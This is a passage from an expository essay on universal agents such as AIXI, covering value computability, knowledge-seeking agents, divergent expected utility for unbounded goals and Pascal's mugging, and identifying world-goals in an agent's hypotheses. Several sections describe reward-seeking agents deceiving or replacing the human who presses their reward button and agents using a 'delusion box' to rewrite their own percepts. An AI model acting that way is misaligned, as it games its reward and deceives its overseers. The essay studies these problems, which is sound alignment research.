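Negative rewards can make the value impossible to approximate from below, even though the discounted sum of rewards is computable and continuous. Suppose an environment runs a program P, gives a single reward of −1 if P halts, and never responds if P runs forever. Under the death reading, the value is −1 if P halts and 0 if it doesn't. A program can approximate this value from above by starting at 0 and switching to −1 if P halts. Approximating it from below would require confirming that P runs forever, which no program can do for every P. Under the ignorance reading, with −1 as the lowest possible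 reward, the missing probability also counts as −1, so the value is −1 whether or not P halts.

Adding a constant to make all rewards non-negative restores lower semicomputability under the death reading, but it can also change which policy is best.

The theorem allows some utility functions that no program can compute, such as the earlier one that assigns 2^(−n) to a press at step n if program n halts. It doesn't apply to the function that assigns 2^(−n) to a press at step n if program n runs forever, because a program can approach that function's scores only from above. AIXI still has a best policy for this second function, since it is also continuous.

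Updating on a history is a complication because it normally means dividing by that history's probability. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent can skip this division when choosing an action, since it would divide every available action's value by the same number. The agent can instead maximise the undivided integral over continuations of the actual history. A policy that is best at the start stays best later, except after histories with probability zero. Each undivided value is lower semicomputable and therefore limit computable. The method that makes ε-optimal AIXI limit computable should then work for these goals too, though Wyeth and Hutter do not state this as a theorem.

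They do say the result is useful for AIXItl, the computable variant of AIXI that Armstrong cites, which searches for proofs about how well programs perform. Lower semicomputable values can help to prove that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of its proof system, and the same holds when a suitable u replaces the reward. This gives some support to Armstrong's premise that computable approximations work for any goal, but only for goals that meet the theorem's conditions.

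### Agents that want knowledge

Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents have goals that depend on their own predictions. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) lists three versions. The "square" agent assigns a history the utility −ξ(history), and the "Shannon" agent assigns it −log ξ(history), where ξ is the agent's mixture. Both prefer histories to which ξ assigns low probability. The third agent maximises information gain, which measures how far the percepts shift the agent's weights between hypotheses.

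The earlier toy case can show how surprise differs from information. Environments A and B had weights 1/2 and 1/4, which normalize to 2/3 and 1/3. Going left returns 0.4 in both, while going right returns 0 in A and 1 in B. We now add a third action, tossing a coin, which returns a random bit in both.

| Action | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 |
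| Right, the first time | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Toss | 1 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise tosses the coin at every step and never finds out which environment it is in. Leike and Hutter say this is why entropy-seeking agents, their name for the Shannon type, do badly in noisy environments. An agent that seeks information goes right once and then has nothing left to learn.

Missing probability can also mislead an entropy-seeking agent. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent has one step left and considers two environments equally likely. If it takes action α, one environment returns 0 and the other returns 1, but each responds with probability 0.1. If it takes action β, both return 0, each with probability 0.5. Only α can distinguish the environments. With the ordinary mixture, however, α scores 0.1 × log₂ 20 ≈ 0.43 bits and β scores 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. The agent therefore takes β and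 learns nothing, because it counts the chance of no response as something to learn. Solomonoff normalisation corrects this by changing the scores to 1 bit for α and 0 for β.

Leike and Hutter therefore define both agents with the normalised mixture and give them a finite lifetime, because otherwise a coin that adds one bit per toss would make the total infinite. They prove that ε-optimal policies are limit computable for entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents, and that exactly optimal policies exist at level Delta-3. They build the values from lower semicomputable quantities using sums, products, divisions and logarithms, which preserve limit computability.

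These upper bounds are the same as for AIXI with the recursive value, but less is known about the values for these goals. Before the interaction starts, the value of discounted reward is lower semicomputable under the conditions above. Leike and Hutter show only limit computability for the knowledge-seeking values, because the logarithms and the normalisation can move an estimate up or down. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem does not strengthen this result, because a program can approach −ξ(history) only from above. Leike and Hutter prove no lower bound for the exactly optimal agents, though they expect that nobody can improve on Delta-3.

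In deterministic computable environments, the value of either knowledge-seeking agent's policy, measured by the agent's own goal, converges to the best achievable, which is not guaranteed for an agent that maximises reward. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never learn. Tor Lattimore combined the two goals in an agent called BayesExp, which explores for a while whenever it expects to gain enough information and otherwise maximises reward. Leike and Hutter expect that BayesExp itself is not limit computable, but they construct a limit computable version by replacing its exactly optimal policies with nearly optimal ones. With geometric discounting, this version's average shortfall from the best achievable expected reward tends to zero in every computable environment.

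A knowledge-seeking agent's goal depends on its predictor. Choosing a different universal machine changes the weights in ξ, and so changes which histories count as surprising. The formula still has a place for the goal, but the goal is undefined until someone specifies the predictor.

### Goals higher in the hierarchy, and later work

Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and say they intend to study utility functions at higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. "Press infinitely often" and the long-run average are such goals. Both are discontinuous, so the existence proof doesn't cover them either. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note from December 2025, Wyeth calls his paper with Hutter an early version without complete proofs and promises a fuller journal version. He doesn't expect it to be easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful,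 and he and Hutter don't try to in the paper.

In June 2026 Wyeth and Hutter published *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, which lays the groundwork for such a study. Wyeth explains in a comment that the values of universal agents combine incomputable predictions with operations on real numbers, such as sums and products. Rules for where these combinations fall in the hierarchy would make it easier to classify an agent with a new goal.

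They also leave open whether an agent that is ignorant of the future should assume the worst. Their theorem gives a mathematical reason to favour pessimism, since pessimistic values are easier to approximate, but they acknowledge that the ignorance interpretation does not itself justify pessimism. They suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalise the mixture instead. *Announcing AIXI Labs*, the July 2026 launch statement of a safety laboratory devoted to AIXI, still listed the right normalisation as an open question.

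A different mixture would avoid the question. In August 2026, Wyeth proved in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* that a mixture of all computable probability measures, and nothing else, can be limit computable. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured the opposite. Since no program can filter out the hypotheses that fall short of a proper distribution, Wyeth's construction repairs them:

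- It runs each program in stages and treats its output as limits on the probabilities of longer and longer strings.
- At every stage it fills in the rest with a standard distribution that respects the limits so far.
- If a program breaks the rules of probability or stops responding, the construction adds no further limits. The result is still a computable distribution, because only finitely many limits apply.
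- A program that defines a proper distribution keeps that distribution unchanged.

The guesses converge, but no one can tell when they have, because a program that seems stuck may produce another output later. The earlier mixture, which kept only programs that print forever, was not even limit computable on some universal machines. Wyeth avoids that result by replacing the defective programs with proper distributions instead of dropping their contribution.

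Wyeth proves this for sequence prediction and suggests that AIXI could use the same kind of mixture. Every history would then be infinite, so a utility function would not have to assign values to finite histories, and the designer would not have to choose between the death and ignorance interpretations. However, the probabilities would be only limit computable. A program could no longer approximate them from below, so the proof that values are lower semicomputable would not carry over.

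## Can a universal agent want an unlimited amount of something?

AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and discounting keeps their total below a fixed limit. Some goals have no natural limit. For an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, the obvious utility function is the number of paperclips. Peter de Blanc proved that a universal agent can't use this kind of function to choose between actions, because the expected utility of every action is infinite or undefined.

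### Utilities that grow faster than probabilities shrink

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, starts with a single choice. The environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number (the action) and returns a whole number (the outcome). The agent has seen the outcomes of finitely many actions, and its hypotheses include every computable function that fits them. The expected utility of a new action k is

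Σ over hypotheses f of p(f) · U(f(k))

where p(f) is the probability of f and U is the utility function. The prior doesn't have to be computable, but some positive computable function of a program's number must stay below that program's weight. AIXI's weights meet this condition. It takes at most about 2 log₂ n bits to specify program number n, so its weight is at least a constant divided by n².

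De Blanc's result is that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. One direction is easy, since an average of numbers between −M and M also lies between −M and M. The other direction goes as follows:

1. Number all programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. No computable function f can stay above B. If one did, we could write a program that works out its own number, p, and prints f(p) + 1. Then B(p) would be larger than f(p).
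2. For each halting program n, construct a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen. If the agent takes action k, this hypothesis runs program n and searches for an outcome whose utility is at least as far from zero as the number that program n prints. The search succeeds because U is computable and unbounded.
3. The number n alone is enough to calculate a positive lower limit on this hypothesis's weight. One divided by that limit is a computable function of n, so B exceeds it for infinitely many n.
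4. Each time this happens, some hypothesis has a utility larger than one divided by its probability, so the product of the two is at least 1. A series with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more can't converge.

A small example needs much less than B. Let m↑↑m stand for a power tower of m copies of m, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 3²⁷. Suppose hypothesis m predicts m↑↑m paperclips and takes m + 100 bits to write down.

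| m | Weight | Paperclips | Weight × paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 1 | 3.9 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 3 | 9.9 × 10⁻³² | 7.6 × 10¹² | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 4 | 4.9 × 10⁻³² | about 10^(8 × 10¹⁵³) | about 10^(8 × 10¹⁵³) |

The first three hypotheses hardly matter, and the fourth outweighs anything an ordinary factory could make. Raising the fixed part of the program's length from 100 bits to a million would make every weight far smaller, but it would not visibly change the product in the last row. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, an undated draft, explains what the fixed part is for. The program contains a hard-coded copy of every observation the agent has made so far, then produces its enormous quantity of value. The copy takes a huge number of bits, but that number is the same for every m.

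A utility function that grows more slowly than the number of clips does not help. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli used logarithmic utility to get a finite expected utility from the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2ⁿ dollars with probability 2⁻ⁿ and so has an infinite expected payoff. But as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out, it is easy to design another lottery whose expected logarithm is infinite. Raising the prize to 2^(2ⁿ) dollars is enough. A universal prior contains all such lotteries, and the search in step 2 finds outcomes large enough for any slow-growing function.

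### Repeated interaction

De Blanc's 2009 paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and perceives over and over. It makes three assumptions:

- **Hypotheses.** Every computable environment has a positive probability, with a computable lower limit as before. The agent may also consider environments that are not computable.
- **Perceptions.** Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions.
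- **No ceiling.** Some program can look at the beginning of a sequence and confirm that its utility is at least a certain number, and these numbers have no upper limit among the sequences that are still possible.

De Blanc warns in his abstract that one assumption may be "not-so-plausible", and he later describes the assumption about perceptions as perhaps the most philosophically questionable. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves. He suggests, but does not prove, that the argument might extend to some goals of other kinds.

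Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity, whatever has happened so far. If utility has no lower limit, the expectation is undefined or minus infinity, and if it has neither limit, it is always undefined. More experience doesn't help, because the environments that cause the problem reproduce the whole history correctly before they do anything strange, so their probabilities never fall below their starting values.

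The third assumption is weaker than computability, which matters for AIXI. AIXI has finitely many possible percepts at each step, and every computable utility function is bounded in that setting. A program that computes such a function can score any history to within 1 after reading a fixed number of steps. There are only finitely many opening segments of that length, so the program outputs only finitely many different scores. A computable utility function can be unbounded only if a single percept can take infinitely many values, which de Blanc allows.

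The total number of paperclips an agent sees, counted one at a time, is not computable, but it is lower semicomputable, which is enough for the third assumption. If the paperclips never stop under even one hypothesis with positive weight, the expected total is infinite.

### The paperclip maximiser's choice

Suppose an agent whose utility is the number of clips can either build a factory, which will almost certainly make a million clips, or melt its steel into useless lumps. Both actions have an expected utility of plus infinity, so the formula gives no reason to prefer the factory.

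Comparing the two actions hypothesis by hypothesis doesn't show which is better either. For every vast number, there is an environment in which that many clips appear only if the agent builds, and another in which they appear only if it melts the steel. By de Blanc's argument, the series of differences contains infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1. Depending on the order in which we add these terms, either building or melting can lead by an amount that grows without limit.

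A computable approximation that considers only programs up to a certain length, and runs them for a limited time, would still choose an action because the sum is finite. But the few programs that output the largest numbers would largely determine the choice, and a slightly higher limit would add new programs that outweigh all the old ones. Better approximations therefore need not converge to any decision.

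Yudkowsky described this vulnerability in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), where a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people by magic if he doesn't get it. The threat is extremely improbable, but 3↑↑↑↑3 is so large that multiplying it by the probability still gives an enormous number. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky regretted not making clear in the original post that the underlying problem is the sum's failure to converge, which happens even if nobody makes a threat. He also noted that only numbers built by at least two rounds of exponentiation are large enough to cause it. A quintillion, the figure in Bostrom's later version of the story, is too small.

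The paperclip goal is Yudkowsky's example of a tractable goal, and de Blanc's theorem does not show that wanting clips is harder than being paid to make them. A person paid by aliens a million dollars per clip would face the same infinite sums if he valued every dollar equally and took every computable hypothesis seriously. The theorem is a more serious problem for Armstrong's claim, at least in the draft version, that AIXI works for any utility function plugged into it. The number of clips is about as simple as a utility function can be, but AIXI's formula no longer ranks any actions when we plug it in.

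### Putting a ceiling on the goal

De Blanc calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest remedy. For example, n clips could have utility n/(n + 10⁹). This function always ranks more clips above fewer, as the plain count does, but the two can lead to different choices when outcomes are uncertain. A certain trillion clips has a utility of about 0.999, and a 99.8 per cent chance of 10¹⁰⁰ clips has an expected utility of about 0.998, so the agent takes the trillion. An agent that simply wanted as many clips as possible would presumably take the gamble.

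If a goal is only a ranking of outcomes, this is still the same goal. But a universal agent never knows its environment, so all its choices are gambles. Its behaviour therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, and that has changed. The designer also has to pick the scale, here a billion clips, and the original goal doesn't determine it.

Philosophers have shown that some cost is unavoidable. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of these defects:

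- It is reckless, and recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain.
- It is timid, and permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is non-transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The agent with a bounded utility function is timid. The plain count is reckless, even before the sums diverge.

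Discounting works only if the number of clips per step also has a limit, because De Blanc's first theorem concerns a single step, and discounting later steps can't help there. Discounting also changes the goal more than a bounded total does. Suppose the agent sees at most one clip per step and discounts by 0.99 per step. An endless supply is then worth 100 if it starts now but only 0.0043 if it starts in 1,000 steps, so the agent would give up the later supply for a single clip today. Discounting has therefore changed how the agent ranks even outcomes that are certain.

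Another remedy is to use an unbounded utility function that is uncomputable. De Blanc's example sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Expected utility then converges if the i-th program has weight 2^(−i), as in the prior he uses for illustration, but it diverges with AIXI's weights. For each d, sequences that begin with d random bits have a total weight of at least about 1/d², up to a constant, and a complexity of about d, so they contribute at least about 1/d. Adding these contributions gives a sum like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite limit. An uncomputable function that grew slowly enough would converge even for AIXI, but it would not describe an ordinary goal such as making paperclips.

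### Changing the agent's beliefs

The agent can keep its goal if its prior changes. Yudkowsky notes that ordinary hypotheses about a universe with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in telescope range don't cause the problem. If the agent were certain that no more than 10⁸⁰ clips could ever exist, the expected number would be finite.

Near-certainty that the limit holds is not enough, because if the agent gives even one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of its probability to the computable environments without this limit, the sum over those environments still diverges. The designer would have to remove them from the prior, and the agent would no longer be universal. It would keep its original goal, but if the world were larger, it could never learn this.

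Speed priors are a less drastic change. Schmidhuber proposed that worlds should be less likely if they take a long time to compute. In *The New AI*, he postulates that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines a variant in which a program of length L that takes t steps to print a string contributes 2^(−L)/t to the string's probability, instead of 2^(−L).

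De Blanc's proof does not apply to this prior because no computable function gives a positive lower bound on the weights. Such a function would give an upper bound on how long any halting program runs, which would solve the halting problem.

Even so, the expected number of clips remains infinite. Suppose the environment must print clips one at a time. Printing n clips takes at least n steps, so the probability of n or more clips is at most 1/n. The expected number is the sum of these probabilities over all n. A short loop that prints clips forever contributes a constant divided by n to each probability, so the sum grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit, although its first 10⁸⁰ terms add up to only about 185.

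The expected-utility sum converges if n clips have utility √n instead of n, so an unbounded utility function can have finite expected utility. It also converges if the utility stays n but the penalty divides by t² instead of t. But for any computable penalty of this kind, some computable utility function grows fast enough to make the sum diverge. For example, if a percept can be a written number, an environment can report 10^t clips after printing about t digits. A designer who relied on a stronger penalty would have to match it to the goal.

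The speed prior also has the practical advantage of being computable. Filan and colleagues show that their version can be computed in at most doubly exponential time, but not in polynomial time. It also predicts well, but only in a smaller class of worlds than Solomonoff's guarantee, which covers every computable source. If a deterministic sequence can be computed in polynomial time, a predictor that uses the speed prior makes a number of errors that grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length.

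The serious objection to the speed prior is that we may have no reason to believe it. Yudkowsky asked in *Pascal's Mugging* whether he should conclude that the galaxies are "tiny lights on a painted backdrop" because a backdrop takes less computation. Schmidhuber accepts a similar consequence in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. He describes an algorithm that runs all programs in phases, doubling each program's time from one phase to the next, and derives that the universe has at most a 50 per cent chance of lasting beyond the history computable in the current phase.

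Yudkowsky's "leverage penalty", based on a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson, penalizes a hypothesis according to how much influence it gives the agent. A hypothesis in which one agent determines the fate of N people gets a penalty of about 1/N, because few of those people could be in that position. Multiplying by the N people at stake cancels the penalty, and the ordinary complexity weights then make the sum converge.

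Yudkowsky could not find a better candidate for a prior than this combination, but it did not satisfy him. An agent that gives a probability of 10⁻⁶⁸ to being as influential as humans on Earth appear to be needs about 226 bits of evidence to change its mind, which its eyes can supply in a fraction of a second. An agent that might affect 10^(10¹⁰⁰) people would need about 10¹⁰⁰ bits, so it could never be convinced of its influence, even by a correct theory of physics.

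The penalty is also harder to justify for paperclips, because an agent might have been any one of N people but could not have been a paperclip. Yudkowsky suggests that the reasoning could apply to any points in a network of causes, which would include paperclips.

### Comparing actions without expected utility

An agent might avoid the problem of infinite sums by comparing actions in some other way. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) replaces the single value "infinity" with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include many infinite values of different sizes. On this scale, a 50 per cent chance of an infinitely valuable gamble is worth half as much as the gamble itself. Ord argues that bounding utility is a premature response to infinities because it changes our values even in finite cases.

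For a universal agent, the method often leaves the answer open. The result depends on the order of addition. In Ord's version of the St. Petersburg gamble, adding the contributions coin flip by coin flip gives ω, his basic infinite number, while adding them by utility level gives about log₂ ω, which is far smaller. Ord adds by utility level. Even then, if the running totals for building the factory and melting the steel keep overtaking each other, the comparison depends on an ultrafilter, which determines which positions in an infinite sequence count. Ord notes that nobody can specify an ultrafilter in finitely many words, so an agent's program could not contain one. He prefers to call such comparisons indeterminate.

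The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano showed in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) that the conflict does not depend on expected utility at all. His argument can be put in terms of clips. Suppose an agent prefers a 50 per cent chance of one clip to nothing, a 50 per cent chance of 3 clips to one for certain, a 50 per cent chance of 9 to 3 for certain, and so on without end. Now consider a lottery, L:

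| Prize in clips | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

We replace every prize in L with the gamble the agent prefers to it. "Nothing" becomes a 50 per cent chance of one clip, one clip becomes a 50 per cent chance of 3, and so on. If every prize improves, the lottery should improve too, a principle Christiano calls dominance. But the new lottery gives one clip with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 3 clips with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, 9 clips with probability 1/16, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in L, so the agent would have to prefer L to L.

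An agent can avoid the contradiction by rejecting dominance for lotteries with infinitely many prizes, or by considering only finite lotteries. A universal agent can't limit itself to finite lotteries, because its prior always contains infinitely many hypotheses. Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities. For people unwilling to do that, he suggested no longer using probabilities to describe uncertainty, though he later became more sympathetic to violating dominance.

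## Can the goal be about the world and not about what the agent perceives?

Every utility function so far has scored the agent's history, which contains only its actions and percepts. De Blanc's paperclip counter, for example, adds up the clips that the agent sees. "My camera shows many diamonds" is a percept goal, because the history alone determines how well the agent has done. A photograph of diamonds taped in front of the lens would satisfy it as well as real diamonds would. "Many diamonds exist" is a world goal, because two worlds can send the agent the same percepts and still contain different numbers of diamonds.

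*Diamond maximizer*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, gives a precise example of a goal about the world. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A diamond counts fully even if it is buried where nobody will ever dig. Vagueness therefore can't be what makes this goal hard to give to a universal agent.

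### Why nobody can find the diamonds in AIXI's hypotheses

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two obstacles to giving an agent a goal about diamonds. The first is that we may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since there could be something beneath quarks. The second is that even if we know exactly what a diamond is, we may be unable to identify diamonds in the agent's model of the world.

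AIXI runs into the second obstacle. Its hypotheses are programs that take in actions and print percepts. A designer knows what the printed symbols mean, because they have to match the signal from the camera, but there is no general rule for interpreting a program's working memory. *Ontology identification* gives the extreme example of a program that predicts the camera feed by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and has a reason to predict the feed. To count diamonds under this hypothesis, a utility function would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and this would work only if the civilisation had already worked out how many diamonds the agent's own world contains.

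Yudkowsky concedes that AIXI-tl can care only about its sense data, and adds that it would not be easy to rebuild it to care about making huge diamonds. He replies that orthogonality requires only one suitable agent for each goal. This reply is enough for the weak form of the thesis, and diamonds are an easy case because people have wanted diamonds and made them.

The reply seems to conflict with his appeal to formulas for agents with unlimited computing power that optimise any given goal. *Ontology identification* calls writing such a program for a goal about diamonds an open problem, even if the agent never needs to reason about itself or about other agents like it. The formulas he has in mind presumably cover goals about percepts, or agents whose world model has a format the designer already knows.

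Yudkowsky also reports a worry of Paul Christiano's, though he cautions that he may be misquoting it. Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some tractable goals can stay stable in powerful but limited AI systems. One possible reason is that a system that retrains its own parts can properly supervise only direct functions of sense data. If Christiano is right, goals about the world would involve a difficulty beyond that of achieving them, which the strong form of the thesis denies.

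### Scoring programs instead of histories

In 2012 Anja Heinisch, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, proposed replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function over complete histories. Heinisch argued that if AIXI gets its reward whenever a man called Bob presses a button, it may threaten Bob, deceive him or have him replaced. Under the proposal, the designer must say in advance which histories contain the things we value, which Heinisch called the really hard question.

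Alex Mennen answered that the new function still takes in only what the agent sees and does. It could give low scores to actions that look like tampering with the camera, but the agent would exploit any gap in the list of forbidden actions. Mennen noticed that AIXI's probability for a history is itself a sum over programs. The rewards can therefore move inside that sum, where each term belongs to a single program, and a utility function can replace them there. The agent then picks the policy with the highest

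Σ over programs q that fit the history so far: 2^(−length of q) · U(q, a)

where a is the sequence of actions that the policy takes when it interacts with q. The program and the actions together determine everything that happens in that hypothetical world, including events that never reach the camera. In Mennen's example, the agent can care about whether a machine prints 0s on a part of its tape that the agent can't see.

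Mennen assumed that U is bounded and proved that a best policy exists if, for each program, U is continuous in the actions. Wyeth and Hutter later used a similar condition for their utility functions over histories.

In 2013, Heinisch showed that the two constructions can express the same preferences. Suppose only two programs fit a certain history. Program A has weight 1/2 and its world contains 3 diamonds, while program B has weight 1/4 and its world contains none. The history's score is the weighted average number of diamonds, (1/2 × 3 + 1/4 × 0) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2. An agent that scores histories this way chooses the same actions as Mennen's agent. So a goal about the world is equivalent to a goal over histories whose scores already include the agent's beliefs about which world produces its percepts.

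The translation makes the goal harder to compute. Even if a program can approach each U(q, a) from below, averaging them requires dividing by the total weight of the programs that fit, which a program can also approach only from below. The estimate can therefore rise or fall, as with Solomonoff's predictions, so the translated function is in general only limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem on lower semicomputable values does not cover such functions. An agent that uses Mennen's sum directly avoids the division.

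### "Save the princess"

Heinisch's 2013 argument is named after a story about a badly chosen goal. The designers assign high numbers to histories in which the agent appears to save a princess, imagining heroic deeds. The agent finds that it is far more likely to save a princess by playing Super Mario.

The story illustrates a problem that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own percepts, and argued that agents would use it whether they sought reward, correct predictions, or a goal defined on observations. Heinisch replied that an agent with a well-specified utility function would not. If the designers identify every environment in which a certain action builds a delusion box, and give that action no credit there, the agent takes that action only when it does some good in the other environments. The proof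 depends almost entirely on the assumption that designers can identify these environments, which would require them to go through infinitely many programs and recognise the ones in which the agent is deceiving itself.

A commenter granted that Mennen's scheme works in AIXI's literal setting, where an agent has unlimited computing power and the universe is computable. But if the real world is at least as complex as the agent, no hypothesis contains the true state of the world, so the agent never applies its utility function to that state. It applies the function to approximations that have survived because they predict percepts well, and these need not be accurate about diamonds. For example, a hypothesis that predicts every pixel correctly but leaves out everything underground would lose no weight, even though it would be badly wrong about the number of buried diamonds.

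Even on the literal reading, an agent can't identify the true program from experience, because any other program that prints the same percepts for the same actions fits the evidence equally well. If such a program is 10 bits shorter than the true one, it starts with 1,024 times as much weight and keeps that advantage forever.

### Fitting the goal to a learned model

The agent can instead learn a model first and then look for the valued thing inside it. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), the agent takes the single most probable program, given its history, as its model and computes utility from that program's internal states. The designer can't know the model in advance, so the goal starts as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", that the agent must match to something in the model.

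In one of his examples, the world consists of three on/off variables, s, r and v. At each step, r copies the previous value of s, and v copies the previous value of r. s turns on if exactly one of r and v was on at the previous step, but this rule fails 1 per cent of the time. The agent sees s and v, but it has a delusion box that lets it replace both readings with values it chooses. It scores a point whenever its action matches r, which its goal describes as "the variable I can't observe".

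After enough training the agent very probably learns this model, and the description picks out r. The agent can then score every time by copying the value of s that it saw one step earlier. If it overrides its readings, it has to work out that value from older ones, which succeeds 99 per cent of the time at first and less often later. Because its goal concerns r and it needs accurate readings to know r, it leaves them alone. Hibbard points out that this incentive disappears if the world is deterministic, because an agent with a correct model no longer needs the readings. He argues from examples and does not prove that agents of this type avoid delusion in general.

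A description may also match nothing in the model, or several things at once. Hibbard concedes that the method will not work in arbitrary environments, though he expects it to work for agents that people design for the physical world. He says a model-based utility function is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment. A universal agent is supposed to need no such knowledge. Hibbard argues that using reward does not avoid the problem, because "the reward signal tells the agent what it should be doing" is already a substantial fact about the environment.

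The description may also match at first but stop matching later. In Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), utility must depend on the agent's entire history because the model does, so one new percept can change what the goal refers to.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) calls the severe form of this an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent that knows classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the motion of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer use its goal to tell which states are better. AIXI avoids such crises because its set of possible percepts never changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since a reward is only a proxy for the changes we want in the world.

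His own proposal is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old utility function. The translation should preserve, as closely as possible, what each model predicts about sensations and the effects of actions. He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten computer searches, the translation matched the new right end to the old one with near certainty and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

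The translation is a finite optimisation problem for models of this size. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and is impractical for large ones.

Fixing the format of all hypotheses in advance would remove the need for a translation. *Ontology identification* explores this idea with "AIXI-atomic", an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms. These hypotheses all represent carbon atoms in the same way, so a short program can count the ones bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. But our universe isn't made of classical atoms. The agent's simplest explanation of quantum experiments would be a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. It would ignore diamonds made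 of quarks, and would behave the same way if it believed in quarks but gave every quark universe the same score.

Nobody had a candidate formula for the seemingly commonsense step in which the agent decides that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and carries on making diamonds. *Ontology identification* suggests looking for a more readable set of hypotheses that can still explain every computable sequence of percepts. If hypotheses were networks of causes and effects, for example, a goal could refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But Christiano found that a distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of the agent, so that the most probable cause of the agent's percepts would be whatever the superintelligence chose.

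### Where computability comes in

Much of this difficulty arises because nobody has defined what it means for an arbitrary program to contain a diamond, which isn't a computability problem. But computability also limits the definitions we could use, as follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

By Rice's theorem, no program can take the text of an arbitrary program and always determine whether that program has a given non-trivial property of its behavior. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It must concern what a program does, such as printing a 1 at some point, so two programs with the same output for every input either both have it or both lack it. The theorem doesn't apply to how a program works or to properties of its text, such as containing fewer than 1,000 symbols.

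The proof also works for utility functions. Suppose a utility function U depends only on which percepts a program would give in response to every possible sequence of actions, over all time, and does not have the same value for every program.

1. Let c be the utility of a program that loops forever and never prints anything. Some other program, D, has a different utility, d.
2. For any program P, write a program Q that first runs P without printing anything. If P halts, Q then behaves exactly like D.
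3. If P halts, Q does what D does, so its utility is d. If P runs forever, Q never prints anything, so its utility is c.
4. Anyone who could compute the utility of Q to within a third of the gap between c and d would know whether P halts.

So no program can compute U from the code, or even approximate it to within a fixed small error. The argument applies to every nonconstant function, including discounted reward. For discounted reward the limit is a familiar one, because a program can still approach the total from below.

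Restricting the hypotheses to programs that never get stuck would make discounted reward computable, because a fixed number of steps would then determine the total to any given precision. But we still couldn't compute whether "a diamond appears at some time". For any program P, a hypothesis Q could report "no diamond" at every step while it runs P and report a diamond if P halts, so deciding whether a diamond ever appears would decide whether P halts. By a theorem of Kreisel, Lacombe, Shoenfield and Tseitin, only continuous functions of the output are computable from the code even in this easier case. We also can't apply the restriction in practice, because no program can determine which hypotheses never get stuck.

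Rice's theorem does not apply to a utility function that depends on internal states. For example, U could add 0.9ᵗ for every machine step t at which a certain memory cell holds a 1. As with the discounted number of button presses, running q for 65 steps gives this sum with an error below 0.01. This works even if q never prints anything, because the machine keeps taking steps when q is stuck in a loop.

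| What the utility function reads | Computable from the code? | Same output, same score? |
|---|---|---|
| Output over all time | No, unless it is constant | Yes |
| Output over all time, if programs never get stuck | Only if it is continuous | Yes |
| Internal states, discounted by machine step | Yes | Not always |
| Whether an internal state ever occurs | No | Not always |

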